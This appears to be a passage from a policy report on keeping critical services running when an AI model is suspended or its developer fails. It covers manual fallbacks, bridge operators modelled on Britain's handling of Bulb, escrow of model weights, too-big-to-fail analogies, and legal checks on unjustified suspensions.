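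Designation would give supervisors better information and direct contact with the developer. In Britain, designated suppliers have to submit annual self-assessments (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*) and keep customers informed during major incidents (Bank of England, *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*). Designation would not reserve any capacity for displaced customers, and it would not help hospitals, because both regimes cover only finance.

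The European Central Bank now recommends that financial firms map their AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A bank that follows this advice should also check that its fallbacks don't all run on the same company's cloud.

### Going back to people

If no other model is available, people have to do the work. Perez proposes a minimum service for hospitals, banks and utilities that would be enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or maintain the water supply, with separate rules for each sector. American continuity rules for health records, the power grid and banks cover emergencies and recovery, but not working without AI.

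A minimum makes manual work much more manageable. In the earlier example, writing discharge letters by hand for 100 patients a day took an extra 25 hours of doctors' time. Suppose only 40 of those patients have a change of medicine or a follow-up test that their own doctor must know about immediately. Writing those 40 letters first would take an extra 10 hours, and the rest could wait a few days. Nobody has set such a minimum for discharge letters, so a regulator would have to decide which patients could safely wait.

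People also need records and time to act. Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and testing whether staff can restore them. A doctor can't write a letter by hand if the patient's notes are accessible only through the suspended system. Perez would also require a delay before an agent's most damaging actions become final, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement, so that staff who take over from a stopped agent could cancel its mistakes. Because delay can also do harm, he would require it only for actions whose risks justify it.

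Perez thinks supervisors should also have a fallback. Without one, a regulator that uses a model to monitor developers might hesitate to suspend that model, or might lose its own tools by suspending it.

A manual fallback also depends on staff who can still do the work, and a study of colonoscopy gives reason for concern. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during the procedure but still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

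Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that the AI weakened their skills, because something else may have changed between the two periods it compares. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Only 19 doctors took part, and the study did not follow them for long enough to show whether their detection rate recovered. Marking suspicious spots on a live image, as the tool does, is also very different from drafting a letter.

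The customer-support agents mentioned earlier seem to have learned from their AI assistant, which suggests that using AI can also improve people's own skills. The colonoscopy doctors may instead have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. If so, manual skill is most at risk where people stop practising the part of the job that the AI does. For example, a bank's fraud staff could lose the ability to spot an odd payment if they spend two years reviewing only payments that a model has flagged.

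Regular practice would help show whether a fallback still works. The hospital could have its doctors write every letter by hand on one working day a month and compare the letters with those from other days. If the practice-day letters took longer to write or got worse from one month to the next, the hospital would need more practice days or a second model.

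## Running the models when the developer cannot

Sometimes a model is safe enough to keep running, but its developer can't run it or shouldn't be trusted to. The developer may be insolvent and unable to pay for computing, a public authority may have seized its machines, or officials may have caught its managers hiding incidents even though outside tests show that the model is sound. In each case, a hospital could keep using the exact model it has tested if somebody else took over the service. A bridge operator is a temporary body that takes over in this way, much as a bridge bank takes over a failed bank's services to depositors. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for one in AI, so the design here is an inference from bankruptcy law and from how other industries have handled failure.

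### More than a file

A bridge operator with only the weights could not answer any requests. The list below is based on how developers serve their models.

| What the operator needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Serving software, which loads the weights onto chips and divides requests among them | Nobody can use the model, or it runs slowly and returns replies in a format that customers' programs can't read |
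| Safety classifiers | The model answers, but with fewer barriers to misuse |
| Monitoring | Attacks, stolen accounts and gradual faults go unnoticed |
| Computing contracts | The cloud company can give the chips to someone else |
| Security keys, which unlock the weights and control who can reach the machines | The operator can't open the file, or can't lock out former staff |
| Customer accounts | The operator can't bill anyone or tell a hospital from an attacker, and every vendor has to reconnect its software |
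| Specialist staff | Outages last longer, and nobody can repair a safeguard that someone has found a way around |

The classifiers matter most for safety, because an operator that took over Fable 5 without them would offer the public something much closer to Mythos 5.

Staff may be the hardest resource to keep. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against hacking. A bridge operator would have no other teams to draw on, and rivals would be trying to hire the people it had. The operator would probably need to offer retention bonuses.

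The law can also delay a transfer. A bankrupt American company can usually keep a useful contract or pass it on, even if the contract forbids this. But Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that this may not apply to non-exclusive licences for other companies' technology. Under the rule that federal appeals courts apply in Delaware and California, the bankrupt company may not even keep using such technology without the licensor's consent. The supplier of one minor component could therefore delay the whole service or demand a high price for its consent.

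Customer accounts raise a privacy problem because a hospital's stored requests contain patients' notes. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that a bankrupt company can sell personal information against its own privacy policy only if a court approves the sale after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. This protection is sensible, but it takes time that a hospital may not have. A developer could avoid the delay by providing for a temporary operator in its privacy policy in advance.

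### Builder.ai's customers

Builder.ai, a British company backed by Microsoft, built apps for other businesses. Its product combined an AI assistant, reusable blocks of software and human developers, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. In May 2025 a lender took $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million, its chief executive said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). In a statement published by Silicon Canals, the company put the sum at over $40 million and said the lenders had cut off its access to the rest, "effectively shutting down our ability to operate". It had dismissed 220 of its 770 staff a month earlier, according to The Stack.

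Builder.ai promised to work with administrators on an orderly process. On the company's LinkedIn page, someone asked how customers would get the code for finished apps they had paid for (The National, 2025). The parent company filed for liquidation in the United States on 2 June, but two months later there was still no administrator in Britain. About 200 former employees could not claim state redundancy pay because they lacked a case number, BusinessCloud (2025) reported. British customers also had no official with a duty to deal with them. If an AI developer failed in the same way, its former employees might include the only people who knew how to restart the service.

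One comment doesn't show how many apps stopped working, and Builder.ai did not supply a model that hospitals and banks relied on. The case is better evidence of how quickly a company can lose the means to operate and how little its customers can do about it. It also left unclear what should legally happen to a bankrupt company's models, since both law firms say it mostly concerned allegations of fraud and exaggerated AI abilities.

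### What section 365(n) protects

American law lets some customers of a bankrupt technology company keep using its technology. In 1988, after a court had allowed a bankrupt firm to cancel a customer's licence, Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee managing the bankrupt company's affairs rejects a contract that licenses intellectual property, the customer can treat the licence as ended or keep its rights and go on paying royalties. But the section's text, as given in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), excludes most rights to "specific performance" (making the other side do what it promised), so a customer that keeps its rights can't insist on repairs or updates.

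A bank that runs a licensed copy of a model's weights on its own machines could benefit. Baker Donelson thinks such a licence probably qualifies if the weights are a trade secret. They count as one only if the developer took reasonable steps to keep them secret, which may be hard to show if it cut its security staff as money ran short. The bank's rights would generally survive a sale of the developer's assets. Its copy would keep working, but nobody would have to fix its classifiers.

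The hospital's software vendor is in a much weaker position because it buys access, not a copy. Baker Donelson warns that a contract for access may fall outside section 365(n). Cooley's *A Reminder Of The Limits Of Section 365(n) Protection* describes a New Hampshire case in which the section gave only limited protection to an agreement that was not mainly a technology licence. Even if the vendor kept all its rights, they would only entitle it to send requests to machines that nobody was paying to run. It could claim damages, but those would arrive late, if at all, and would not restore the service. The hospital itself has no contract with the developer.

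Section 365(n) applies only in bankruptcy. It does not give customers a right to use a model that a government has suspended, even if they hold a copy of it.

### Escrow and the risk of another copy

Customers can ask for more protection by contract. In an escrow arrangement, a neutral agent holds a copy of a supplier's software and releases it after a specified event, usually insolvency. Baker Donelson recommends including model weights and says such arrangements are becoming more popular as AI vendors fail.

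A deposit of weights alone would leave the customer with most of the problems in the table above, so the deposit should also include the serving software, the classifiers and instructions for running them. The agent could test the deposit by loading it onto rented machines and comparing its answers with those of the live service, and would have to repeat the test for each new version. A large bank might have the staff and chips to use what it received, but a hospital almost certainly would not, so the agent should be able to release the deposit to a bridge operator that serves many customers at once.

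The main objection to escrow is theft. If each copy has a chance t of being stolen in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one of n copies is

1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

If each copy has, for illustration, a 1% chance of being stolen (t = 1%), the risk that at least one is stolen is 1% when only the developer has a copy and about 2% when an escrow agent holds a second. If twenty banks each insisted on holding their own copy in addition to the developer's, the risk would be 19%. In practice, some copies would be less well guarded than others, and a thief would look for the worst-guarded one. Nobody can switch off a stolen copy, so handing out copies to protect users from a suspension could make every future suspension less effective.

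The agent can reduce this risk by holding the weights encrypted and splitting the key, for example so that opening the file requires any two of the developer, the agent and a court. It may be better still to make no new copy, because a cloud company that serves the model already has the weights on its machines. The agent could then hold only the keys, the instructions and a legal right to use them. The release terms should also distinguish between causes, allowing release if the developer becomes insolvent but not if the models were suspended because they are dangerous.

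### How Britain ran Bulb

The British government's handling of the energy supplier Bulb shows how a public authority can protect all of a company's customers together, rather than one at a time through contracts. Bulb bought gas and electricity on wholesale markets and sold them to 1.5 million customers. When wholesale prices became volatile in 2021, suppliers began to fail, and 29 had failed by May 2022. The energy regulator, Ofgem, usually moved a failed supplier's customers quickly to another company. But officials doubted that rivals could absorb more than a million households at once, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023).

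On 24 November 2021 the High Court put Bulb into special administration, a procedure that Parliament had created for energy suppliers in 2011 and nobody had used before. An ordinary administrator works for the creditors and might have no reason to keep a critical service going. Bulb's administrators instead had a duty, set out in the UK government's *Bulb SAR*, to keep energy flowing at the lowest cost reasonably practicable until the special administration was no longer needed. Parliament could give an AI bridge operator a similar duty, but it would need to add that safety comes before continuity.

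The court appointed three people from Teneo, an advisory firm, to run Bulb. They answered to the court for their statutory duties, while the energy ministry controlled their funding and Ofgem kept regulating Bulb like any other supplier. This arrangement would suit a developer guilty of misconduct, because its managers would lose control but its engineers could stay, and the safety regulator would not be running the company it supervises.

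Officials had prepared well for the first day. Between 2018 and 2020 they had rehearsed the failure of a large supplier and written a handbook with templates for the court application and the funding agreement. But the handbook had no guidance on how an administrator should buy energy. The ministry told Teneo to buy mostly a day ahead, against Ofgem's advice to fix at least some prices in advance. Teneo estimated that this saved £241 million, but it could have raised costs instead. An AI operator would have a similar choice between renting chips by the day and committing to a longer contract, so its handbook should include guidance on that choice.

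Bulb's customers noticed little change. The administrators reported normal service, and the charity Citizens Advice said nobody had reported significant changes. Finding a buyer was much harder. The administrators' bankers approached 77 companies and investors in February 2022 and eventually received one final bid, from another supplier, Octopus. The transfer took place on 20 December, 13 months after Bulb failed. Octopus says it offered every employee a job and 94% stayed, according to National Sustainability News' *Octopus Energy pays £3bn for Bulb bailout*.

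The government had agreed to provide up to £1.7 billion to run Bulb, and the administrators drew £1.14 billion in cash. The sale required even more government money. Octopus paid £113 million for the customers, but the ministry put in £160 million to cover liabilities that came with them, lent another £1.06 billion and paid for their energy until the end of March 2023. The Independent's *Bulb administration to cost £60m, MPs told* reported that administrators, lawyers and bankers were expected to cost about £60 million in all.

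Estimates of the public cost fell as energy prices did:

| Date of estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | £6.49 billion | Official forecast of total funding |
| January 2023 | £3.02 billion | Total funding, before repayment |
| January 2023 | £246 million | Funding that Octopus was not expected to repay |
| June 2024 | About £6 million | Shortfall after Octopus's repayment of nearly £3 billion |

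The last figure comes from The Independent's *Octopus Energy to repay £3bn of taxpayer money used for Bulb takeover*. Octopus made its final payment on 30 September 2024. NotLtd's *UK Government nets £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* describes the result as a gain for the state, but that profit is on the sale and doesn't include the more than £1 billion the government had already spent running Bulb. The net cost was probably close to zero, although the Public Accounts Committee noted that the ministry would calculate the final figure only when the administration ended.

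The outcome was partly luck, because the size of Octopus's repayment depended on an earlier estimate of energy costs, and prices then fell. Bulb was also easier to run than an AI developer would be, because gas is the same from any supplier and nobody had to keep repairing safeguards against attackers.

### Four possible operators

Teneo's administrators were able to run Bulb without being energy traders because Bulb's staff stayed. An AI developer's staff have rarer skills, so the choice of operator matters more. The comparison below is an inference, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements with a widely used model.

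| | Court-appointed administrator | Cloud company hosting the model | Rival developer | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knows insolvency but depends on the developer's engineers | Can run the machines but may not understand the safeguards | High, though it has to learn an unfamiliar model | Low, unless it has hired engineers in advance |
| Conflict of interest | Earns more the longer the job lasts | May sell a competing model | Wants the customers and could copy the design | May be a large customer or a party to the dispute |
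| Security | Can leave the weights where they are | Already holds them | Probably needs a new copy | May need a new copy, which foreign spies would want |
| Public trust | Fairly high, because a court supervises it | Mixed | Low among the developer's staff and investors | Varies by country, and lowest among foreign customers |

A cloud company is the most practical choice to supply the machines. If the developer runs out of money, the cloud company can leave the model in place and keep charging its customers. But it can't keep the service running when an order covers the model. Customers who used Fable 5 through a cloud company lost access this way in June 2026. Hosting the model in another country may not help either. NEPIC, a British industry group, warns that hosting a model in the UK doesn't stop a technology company from connecting to the data centre and shutting it down.

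Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led to the June order. If a cloud company like Amazon stood to take over a suspended developer's customers, it would have a reason to report minor flaws, and people might doubt its reports of serious ones. A rule limiting the host's payment to its costs would weaken this incentive.

A rival developer has the best engineers for the job, but it also has the worst conflict of interest because it would be offering customers its own models. When David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, he argued that the United States had at least five leading developers and that if one failed, others would take its place (ProgramBusiness' *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout For AI*). That is a reasonable argument against rescuing shareholders, but the hospital would still need time to test a rival's model. Rivals are more useful as developers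 for customers to switch to than as temporary operators of the suspended models.

A government body has the clearest authority after a seizure, and it need not make a profit. But a government that ran a developer's models could remove restrictions it disliked, such as those behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It might also be able to read requests from foreign banks and hospitals, which would give them good reason to stop using the models. An independent body with a narrow legal duty would reassure these users more than a ministry would.

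In an insolvency, the best arrangement is probably for a court-appointed administrator to take legal control, pay the developer's engineers to stay, and leave the model on the cloud company's machines. In a misconduct case, the administrator would also need outside evaluators with the power to stop the service, since the developer's own safety reports might be unreliable. After a seizure, the government could hand the machines to the same kind of administrator instead of running them itself.

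### Who pays

A developer can lose money overall even when its existing models earn more than they cost to run, for instance because it spends heavily on training new ones. A bridge operator would stop that training and would not have to pay the developer's old debts from its monthly income. The budget below uses illustrative figures, in millions of dollars a month.

| | All customers stay | Half leave | Only critical services continue |
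|---|---|---|---|
| Customer fees | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Inference | −60 | −30 | −6 |
| Safety, security and other staff | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Administrator and advisers | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +15 | −5 | −21 |

Fees cover inference in every column, but they don't always cover the other costs, which stay at 25 however few customers remain. If s is the share of customers who stay, the service breaks even when

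100s = 60s + 25

so the operator needs to keep 62.5% of them. This is a reason to reassure customers early, because each one that leaves makes the service harder to fund for the rest.

The result depends heavily on the computing contract. If the developer had promised to pay for 60 of computing regardless of use, losing half the customers would produce a shortfall of 35 instead of 5. An American administrator could reject such a contract and negotiate a smaller one if the cloud company agreed.

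Fees for some models may not even cover the cost of inference. Baker Donelson cites forecasts that many AI startups will fail, partly because their inference costs are growing faster than their revenue. If inference cost 120 for every 100 of fees, the operator would lose 45 a month with all its customers and 35 with half of them. It would have to raise prices or close the service to less important users.

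Public money is most clearly needed in the last column of the table, where only critical services continue. To break even, the operator would have to charge these services 3.1 times the old price. A bank could perhaps pay that for a few months, but a public hospital might not be able to. Covering the shortfall for six months would cost $126 million, which officials could compare with the harm of losing the services.

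Even a profitable bridge needs cash at the start. If customers pay two months late, the operator in the first column must find $170 million before it receives anything. A public loan would be enough, since the fees would later repay it. When Bulb failed, the law allowed the government to recover any final shortfall from energy suppliers, and so from their customers, but no equivalent levy on AI developers exists. Officials had also drafted a template funding agreement in advance, so Bulb's was ready in the month the company failed. An AI administrator would have to start by asking a finance ministry for money while the cloud company waited to be paid.

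## Stopping continuity plans from shielding the developer

Continuity plans make a suspension less harmful, but they can also give developers and users reasons to deepen the dependence that makes officials hesitate.

A developer may want hospitals and banks as customers partly because each one makes officials more reluctant to suspend its model. A discount for hospitals could be a cheap way to make suspension less likely. Leicht thinks OpenAI's deals with companies and foreign governments work similarly, giving those partners a stake in its survival and a reason to lobby for it.

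Users can make the problem worse if they expect exemptions and don't prepare, as some users of Huawei's equipment apparently did. When a hospital gets more time because it was unprepared, other hospitals have reason to expect the same.

### Why users may crowd onto one supplier

Banks may take the same risks as their rivals because they expect a rescue if many fail together. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, attribute this to the costs of the rescue. In their model, banks can grow faster by relying on short-term debt, but then need new money if a crisis comes. The central bank can help by making borrowing cheaper, which transfers money from savers to banks in proportion to what the banks borrow. Cheaper borrowing also has costs that stay much the same however many banks need help, such as loans for worthless projects and more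 risk-taking before the next crisis.

Because of these fixed costs, the central bank acts only if many banks are in trouble, so a bank that runs short of money can borrow cheaply only if many others run short too. Each bank's risk-taking therefore makes risk-taking more attractive to the others. As Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Banks even prefer risks that will go wrong at the same time.

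Hospitals could have a reason to choose the same AI developer, because officials are more likely to grant an exemption when many hospitals depend on the suspended model. This is an inference, and the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 20 hospitals would each suffer 10 units of harm if a suspension caught them without a replacement. Officials can exempt them from the suspension, but keeping the model running causes 100 units of expected harm, however many hospitals use it. Officials therefore grant an exemption only if more than ten unprepared hospitals depend on the model.

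| | Five hospitals with each of four developers | All 20 with one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss if officials suspend one developer without exemptions | 50 | 200 |
| Expected harm from an exemption | 100 | 100 |
| What officials do | Refuse an exemption | Grant one |
| Loss to each unprepared hospital | 10 | 0 |

Now suppose that a replacement costs each hospital 1, and that each developer has a 25% chance of being suspended during the contract. If the hospitals are spread across developers, a hospital without a replacement expects to lose 2.5, so each hospital buys one. If the other 19 all use one developer and have no replacement, the last hospital can join them and save the cost of a replacement, even if a rival's model is slightly better. Preparing all 20 hospitals would cost 20, while leaving them unprepared causes an expected harm of 25 (25% × 100), much of which may fall on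 people with no connection to the hospitals.

The outcome depends on what each hospital expects of the others. If the other 19 have replacements, the last one will get no exemption and needs a replacement too. But if eleven hospitals using the same developer stay unprepared through ignorance, the other nine can safely stay unprepared too. Farhi and Tirole similarly argue that banks that misjudge their own risks encourage other banks to take more risk.

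The crowding effect weakens if officials can target exemptions precisely. If each exempted hospital adds a separate danger, having 19 others in the same position doesn't help it. Hospitals also choose models for quality and price, and there is no public evidence that any has chosen one for protection from a suspension.

Farhi and Tirole conclude that regulators must act before a crisis, because they have little choice but to help once every bank is exposed. In their model, the best rule makes banks limit their short-term debt or hold enough liquid assets. If regulation is costly, it should cover only the institutions that officials would be most tempted to rescue. The AI equivalent would be to require a tested replacement for every gold-tier service. Breaking up banks does not help in the model, because small banks that take the same risk need rescuing together. Likewise, splitting a developer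 into two companies would help little if both served the same flawed model.

### What happened to big banks' funding advantage

Lenders charge a large bank less interest if they expect a government to rescue it. Economists adjust this discount for the bank's risk to estimate how much protection investors think the bank has. They can therefore use the discount to test whether reforms such as living wills reduced the expectation of a rescue.

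The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) estimated the advantage from the prices of bonds, shares and credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a default. The advantage jumped in the 2008 crisis and again in 2011, then declined from 2012 as the reforms took effect, though the evaluation doesn't claim that the reforms caused the decline. It did not fall significantly below its pre-crisis level, but that level is a poor benchmark because investors were underestimating risk at the time.

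*Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, uses share prices to estimate how much lower a return investors accepted on the most important banks' shares than on those of other large banks. The gap was 1.57 percentage points a year before the financial crisis, 2.37 points between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37 points after the reforms.

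Comparisons within a single banking group are more convincing, because a change in the group's overall health can't easily explain a gap between its companies. The Financial Stability Board found that since 2014 insuring the debt of parent companies had become more expensive relative to insuring that of their subsidiaries. The parent companies' lenders would bear losses under most resolution plans, so the rise suggests investors thought the authorities might use those plans.

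An earlier post on the same blog, Liberty Street Economics' *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2018), by Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina, estimates how living wills affected banks' cost of capital. No identical banks were exempt, so Cetorelli and Traina compared each covered bank with a synthetic one built to match how it looked before the rule began. Living wills appeared to raise the covered banks' cost of capital by about 0.22 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of their funding costs, which came to about $42 billion a year in total. The increase was larger for banks that had posed more risk to the financial system in 2011, which is consistent with the rule having reduced hopes of a rescue. But regulators introduced other rules for large banks in the same years, so the estimate probably includes some of their effects. Cetorelli and Traina think it may still be too low, because living wills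 should also make banks safer and so cheaper to fund.

More recent research finds that much of the protection remains. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimate that, after adjusting for insolvency risk, the largest US banks' cost of wholesale debt rose about 170% after the crisis. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), their model puts the chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses at about 5% before the crisis and 10 to 20% since. The average implied chance of a bailout was still roughly 87%.

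*Systemic at Home* (Deen and Dimitrov, 2026) studied 32 large European banks from 2008 to 2024. Banks with assets worth more than half of their home country's annual output paid at least 30% less for credit risk than comparable banks, and this advantage lasted through 2024. It shrank when investors doubted the home government's finances. Being officially labelled a globally important bank brought no measurable advantage. If AI works the same way, refusing to label a developer critical won't remove its protection, because the protection comes from how much the country depends on it.

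Investors also respond to what governments do in a real failure. After Switzerland arranged the sale of Credit Suisse instead of using the bank's resolution plan, the premium for holding bonds that should absorb losses under such plans fell in Switzerland, the euro area and the UK, according to *The credibility of bail-in* (2026), a study of 94 banks. The premium fell most for weaker banks, and investors paid less attention to news about individual banks' earnings. The price of safer bonds hardly moved, which suggests that investors had changed their view of who would bear the losses from a failure, not of how likely a failure was.

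Governments have kept using public money for small and medium-sized banks too, even in some countries with well-developed resolution rules. The Financial Stability Board counted three resolutions of domestically important banks between 2016 and its evaluation, and none of a globally important one. In *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, Hellwig (2021) argues that important gaps remained in funding, government backstops and the politics of resolution. Living wills probably helped reduce the funding advantage, but nobody has cleanly separated their effect from those of higher capital and closer supervision.

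### Six rules and how a developer could game them

Nobody appears to have published rules to stop AI continuity plans from protecting developers. The six rules below are inferences from experience with banks, drug factories and technology bans.

| Rule | What it would cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on a suspension from risk alone, and settle continuity separately | Some suspensions would do more harm than good | Lobby for exemptions so broad that the model is hardly suspended |
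| Require a credible plan before sales to critical services | Hospitals wait longer for better models, and small developers struggle to enter the market | Sell through a reseller, or call a live service a pilot |
| Bar new critical customers if the plan fails a review | Hospitals have fewer suppliers to choose from | Sign customers just before the review, or expand existing accounts |
| Charge for the dependence that remains | Prices rise, and regulators need staff to measure dependence | Understate how long customers need to switch |
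| Put end dates on exemptions | Some users lose a service before they can replace it | Make leaving slow, then point to the users who are still there |
| Hold live drills | Staff lose working time, and patients face some risk | Choose well-prepared volunteers and an agreed date |

The rule would fix the threshold in advance, by weighing the danger against the disruption that well-prepared users would suffer. Officials could then decide from risk alone without contradicting the threshold model. With the earlier figures, the safety authority would suspend any model with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm, even if the developer's customers were badly prepared.

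The rule can produce bad decisions in individual cases, such as the earlier one in which a suspension would cause disruption of 8 to avert an expected harm of 5. A separate continuity authority could reduce the disruption by granting notice, exemptions or a wind-down licence, as long as the remaining danger stayed within a limit set by the safety authority. But governments would probably not keep to the rule if the disruption were 80, so it is credible only if the other rules have already kept dependence low. The continuity authority would also need independence from the industry, just as Farhi and Tirole argue that central banks need independence from the financial industry as well as from politicians.

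The rules on plans and new customers work best together, because a regulator can enforce them without cutting anyone off. US regulators did something similar when they barred Wells Fargo from certain kinds of expansion after rejecting its living will. The limit should be on how much critical work a model does, so that a developer can't avoid it by selling more to hospitals it already serves. It should also count work for customers who buy through a cloud company.

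After the too-big-to-fail reforms, the largest banks lost some market share at home, but the Financial Stability Board found no material effect on the supply of credit because other lenders stepped in. AI has fewer leading suppliers, so if two failed a review at once, a regulator might approve a weak plan to make sure hospitals still had a supplier. The regulator could let small developers start with a few critical customers and a simpler plan. Otherwise, the paperwork would push hospitals towards the largest suppliers and increase concentration.

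For the charge, a regulator could multiply the annual chance of a suspension by the number of days a service would be without a replacement and by the harm to outsiders per day. If a bank's fraud screening had a 5% chance of suspension, a gap of 14 days and a harm of $200,000 a day, the charge would be

0.05 × 14 × $200,000 = $140,000 a year

The bank and its developer would save money if they could close the gap for less than the charge. The regulator could check the stated gap in a drill and collect back payments if the actual gap was longer. The charge per service should also rise as more critical services rely on the same model, to offset the advantage of relying on a model that many others use.

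Isch‑Taudien, Monnet and Niepelt (2026), in *Pricing liquidity support*, make a related argument about Switzerland's proposed public backstop for large banks. They find that it subsidizes certain bondholders even before anyone uses it, so corrective measures should be in place before the government activates it. Niepelt, Monnet and Taudien (2025), in *Liquidity Crisis Support made in Switzerland and the Too-big-to-fail Subsidy*, put the benefit to UBS's senior debt alone at about $2.9 billion a year, using 2022 data. Developers and users who have paid an AI charge for years may feel entitled to an exemption, so the law should state that payment brings no right to one.

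An end date needs to be extendable for services that can't switch providers in time. To prevent repeated extensions, the continuity authority could require the user to show what it has done to switch, and charge the developer a fee that doubles with each extension. The developer would then lose money by making it hard to export data or connect to a rival. The authority would still have to tell genuine delays from staged ones.

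Drills should be unannounced and involve many users at once, to test whether rivals have the capacity for them all. If writing discharge letters by hand takes a hospital's doctors 25 extra hours a day, as estimated earlier, four one-day drills a year would take 100 hours of their time. Interrupting fraud screening is riskier, so a bank could start with a small share of its payments and keep the ordinary service ready to take over.

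### When suspension becomes too easy

Anything that makes a justified suspension less harmful does the same for an unjustified one, which can make officials more willing to order it. Suppose an official thinks a model is safe but would gain politically from punishing its developer, and values that gain at 3. Suspending the model isn't worthwhile if the official will be blamed for a disruption of 8, but it becomes worthwhile if good planning reduces the disruption to 1. The risk of unjustified suspensions is more than theoretical, given the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military contract terms and its failure to give details in the June 2026 letter.

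The disruption a suspension would cause is a poor protection against abuse of the power to suspend. It protects a developer with many hospitals as customers but not a new company with none, whatever the merits of either case. It also protects dangerous models as much as safe ones. Legal safeguards can target bad orders more precisely.

The easiest of these measures is to give the developer reasons for the suspension. The order could name the suspected fault and the evidence for it, with secret material shown only to staff with security clearance. The developer could then start repairs at once, and a pretext would be easier to expose. But officials can write a plausible reason for a political decision, and a developer may be unable to challenge evidence it can't share with outside experts.

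A deadline would make officials justify the suspension order again. The order might lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel with its own technical staff confirmed it. Such a limit would have shortened the 19-day suspension in June by at most five days. O'Brien and colleagues include the opposite default among their options, banning a model's re-release until an independent review approves it. That is safer if the panel needs months to test the model, but a wrongly suspended developer would have to wait. One compromise would be an early deadline for showing that the order had reasonable grounds and a later one for testing whether the model is safe.

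Compensation would help a developer survive a mistaken order and make the government bear part of the cost. If it is too generous, it brings back the hesitation that continuity planning was meant to remove. Suppose officials must pay an amount C whenever a suspected danger turns out not to exist, and they count the payment as a cost. With D for the disruption and H for the harm at stake, they suspend only if the probability of harm is above

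(D + C) / (H + C)

With a disruption of 1 and a harm of 100, the threshold for ordering a suspension is about 1% without compensation. Compensation of 10 raises it to 11/110, or 10%. Paying only when a panel finds that the order lacked reasonable grounds at the time would leave an honest official's threshold almost unchanged. Users who lost a critical service because of such an order should also be able to claim.

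In an emergency, these safeguards mostly take effect after the suspension. If officials say that an attack is hours away, a panel can't test the claim before the model stops, and the developer may permanently lose customers over a false alarm. Compensation paid from general taxes may not deter a minister who bears none of it personally. A determined government could also renew an order on new grounds each time it lost a review. Requiring two officials from separate agencies to sign the first order would make abuse harder but add some delay, and it wouldn't help if both answered to the same president.

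### Who should pay

Who should pay for continuity depends on whether the cost comes from writing plans, keeping replacements ready, running essential services during an emergency, or compensating people when an order was wrong.

| | Case for paying | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They control the model's safety and profit from the dependence | An insolvent developer can't pay, and a solvent one may pass the cost on |
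| Users | They choose the supplier and know their own work best | Hospitals have tight budgets, and patients don't choose the model |
| Taxpayers | The state has money at once, and everyone benefits from working hospitals and payments | Developers and users have less reason to prepare |

Developers should pay for their own continuity plans and pay the charge on remaining dependence. They would probably pass some of this on in higher prices, as the Financial Stability Board says banks may do with the cost of their reforms. Higher prices for hard-to-replace models would at least give users a reason to choose something else. The board also distinguishes costs to a company from costs to society, and a charge that makes a developer pay for harm it would otherwise impose on others is mainly a cost to the company.

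Users are best placed to pay for their own replacements, since only a hospital, for example, knows whether its doctors can work from paper for a day. Taxpayers fund a public hospital's replacement anyway, so the health ministry should include that cost when it compares AI with other ways of doing the work. Otherwise a model may look cheapest only because nobody has paid for a replacement.

Emergency funding is harder to allocate because someone has to provide it immediately. International standards for bank resolution call for either a fund the industry pays into in advance or a way to recover the cost from the industry afterwards. But in 2021 the Financial Stability Board found that in many cases authorities had only begun to work out how much money a failing bank would need and where it would come from.

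Recovering the cost afterwards also means that the surviving developers pay the bill and the one that failed pays nothing. A fund built in advance avoids this. In the earlier example, a bridge operator serving only critical customers had a shortfall of $126 million over six months. Five developers could build up that sum in ten years by paying an average of about $2.5 million each a year, with those whose models are hardest to replace paying more. If a developer failed before the fund was full, the government could lend the rest and recover it from later payments.

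Taxpayers should bear the cost of a suspension that had no reasonable grounds, because a government could otherwise punish a developer by making it pay for continuity. If the order was reasonable but mistaken, it might be fair for the industry fund to keep critical services running while the developer bears its own lost revenue. That would be hard on a developer that had done nothing wrong, but full compensation would make officials slower to act against the next developer.
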